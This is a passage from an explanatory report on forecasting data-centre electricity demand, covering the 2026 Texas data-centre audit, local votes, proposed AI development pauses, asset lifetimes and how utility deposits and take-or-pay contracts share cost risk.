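A government can quickly overturn a forecast, as Texas showed in August 2026. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and halted all of these projects until the audit was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Developers who fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community may lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of load (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026).

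Within ten days the EIA had lowered its short-term outlook for Texas demand, according to *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (McDonnell, 2026). Argus Media reported that the pause also interrupted ERCOT's own attempt to clean up its queue, a study called Batch Zero that groups projects of 75 megawatts or more with financial commitments. Officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast, and they aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

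Local opposition may matter more over time than a single pause. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. A developer rejected by one county can apply to another, so the votes will probably affect where data centres are built more than the national total, unless most places with good grid connections refuse them. This makes local forecasts especially unreliable, which matters because utilities build for local demand.

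The heads of AI companies have proposed limits. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Such a limit could stop the largest training runs without reducing the use of existing models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If electricity use is growing by 14 per cent a year, a 90-day wait that delayed all of that growth would lower use in any later year by about 3 per cent, and ten such waits would lower it by more than a quarter.

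AI that speeds up its own development could raise or lower electricity use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The same research can produce both new uses for computing and ways to do each calculation with less electricity, so faster progress widens the range of possible outcomes.

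An energy shock is also under way. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* highlights "profound uncertainty" from a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil (Evans, 2026, in *IEA*). The shock is speeding up the switch from fuels to electricity, so data centres may face higher power prices and more competition for grid connections. Dupree's revision after the oil embargo was too small, and a first revision to this year's projections may also be too small.

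### Chips, buildings and power stations

The assets a data centre depends on wear out at very different rates. The table's building times for power stations and lines come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and apply to the United States.

| Asset | Time to plan and build | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Under a year once ordered, if chips are available | About 6 years |
| Data-centre building | 1 to 3 years | Several decades |
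| Large gas power station | About 4 years | 30 to 40 years |
| Overhead transmission line | More than 10 years | 40 years or more |
| Nuclear power station | Nearly 20 years for the latest expansion | At least 40 years |

If servers last six years, those running in 2050 will be about the fourth set after today's. The owner of a data centre can decide three or four times whether to replace them, and can choose more efficient machines or leave the building empty. A gas power station that opens in 2030 will probably still be running in 2050, and a transmission line approved now may have had only ten or fifteen years of use by then. A utility makes its main decision once, near the start, when it knows least. Building in stages helps, but a transmission line has to be built to its full length before it is useful.

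### Deposits and minimum payments

Utilities increasingly ask data centres to share this risk by paying deposits and non-refundable fees before construction. If each application costs a developer $20 million, four applications for one site cost $80 million, so developers drop some of the duplicates. The queue then reflects real demand more closely, which improves the forecast.

Minimum payments, also called take-or-pay terms, apply after construction. In a hypothetical example that ignores interest and fuel, a utility spends $1.2 billion on a power station and lines for one data centre and plans to recover the money evenly over 40 years, or $30 million a year. The data centre closes after five years.

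| Terms | The data centre pays ($ million) | Cost left over ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only while it operates | 150 | 1,050 |
| Pays at least 85% for 12 years, cost spread over 40 years | About 330 | About 870 |
| Pays at least 85% for 12 years, cost spread over 12 years | 1,095 | 105 |

A contract like AEP Ohio's covers much less of the utility's costs than one might expect from the 85 per cent figure if the utility spreads those costs over the life of the plant. Recovering them during the contract protects other customers far better, but it more than triples the data centre's yearly bill and may drive the data centre to another state. Any cost still unrecovered when the contract ends matters less where demand is growing, because another customer can take over the capacity, but in a general slump in AI there might be no such customer. The utility also needs a deposit or a guarantee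 from a stronger parent company, because the data centre's owner might be a company with few assets that could go bankrupt and stop paying.

None of these terms helps if the forecast is too low. Regulators can prepare for that by requiring data centres to use less power when it is short. A Texas law of June 2025 imposes such requirements, along with disclosure rules, on loads of 75 megawatts or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. If a data centre can cut its use for a few hours on the hottest days, the grid operator can connect it before new power stations are ready, and the utility can wait a little longer to see how much demand arrives.
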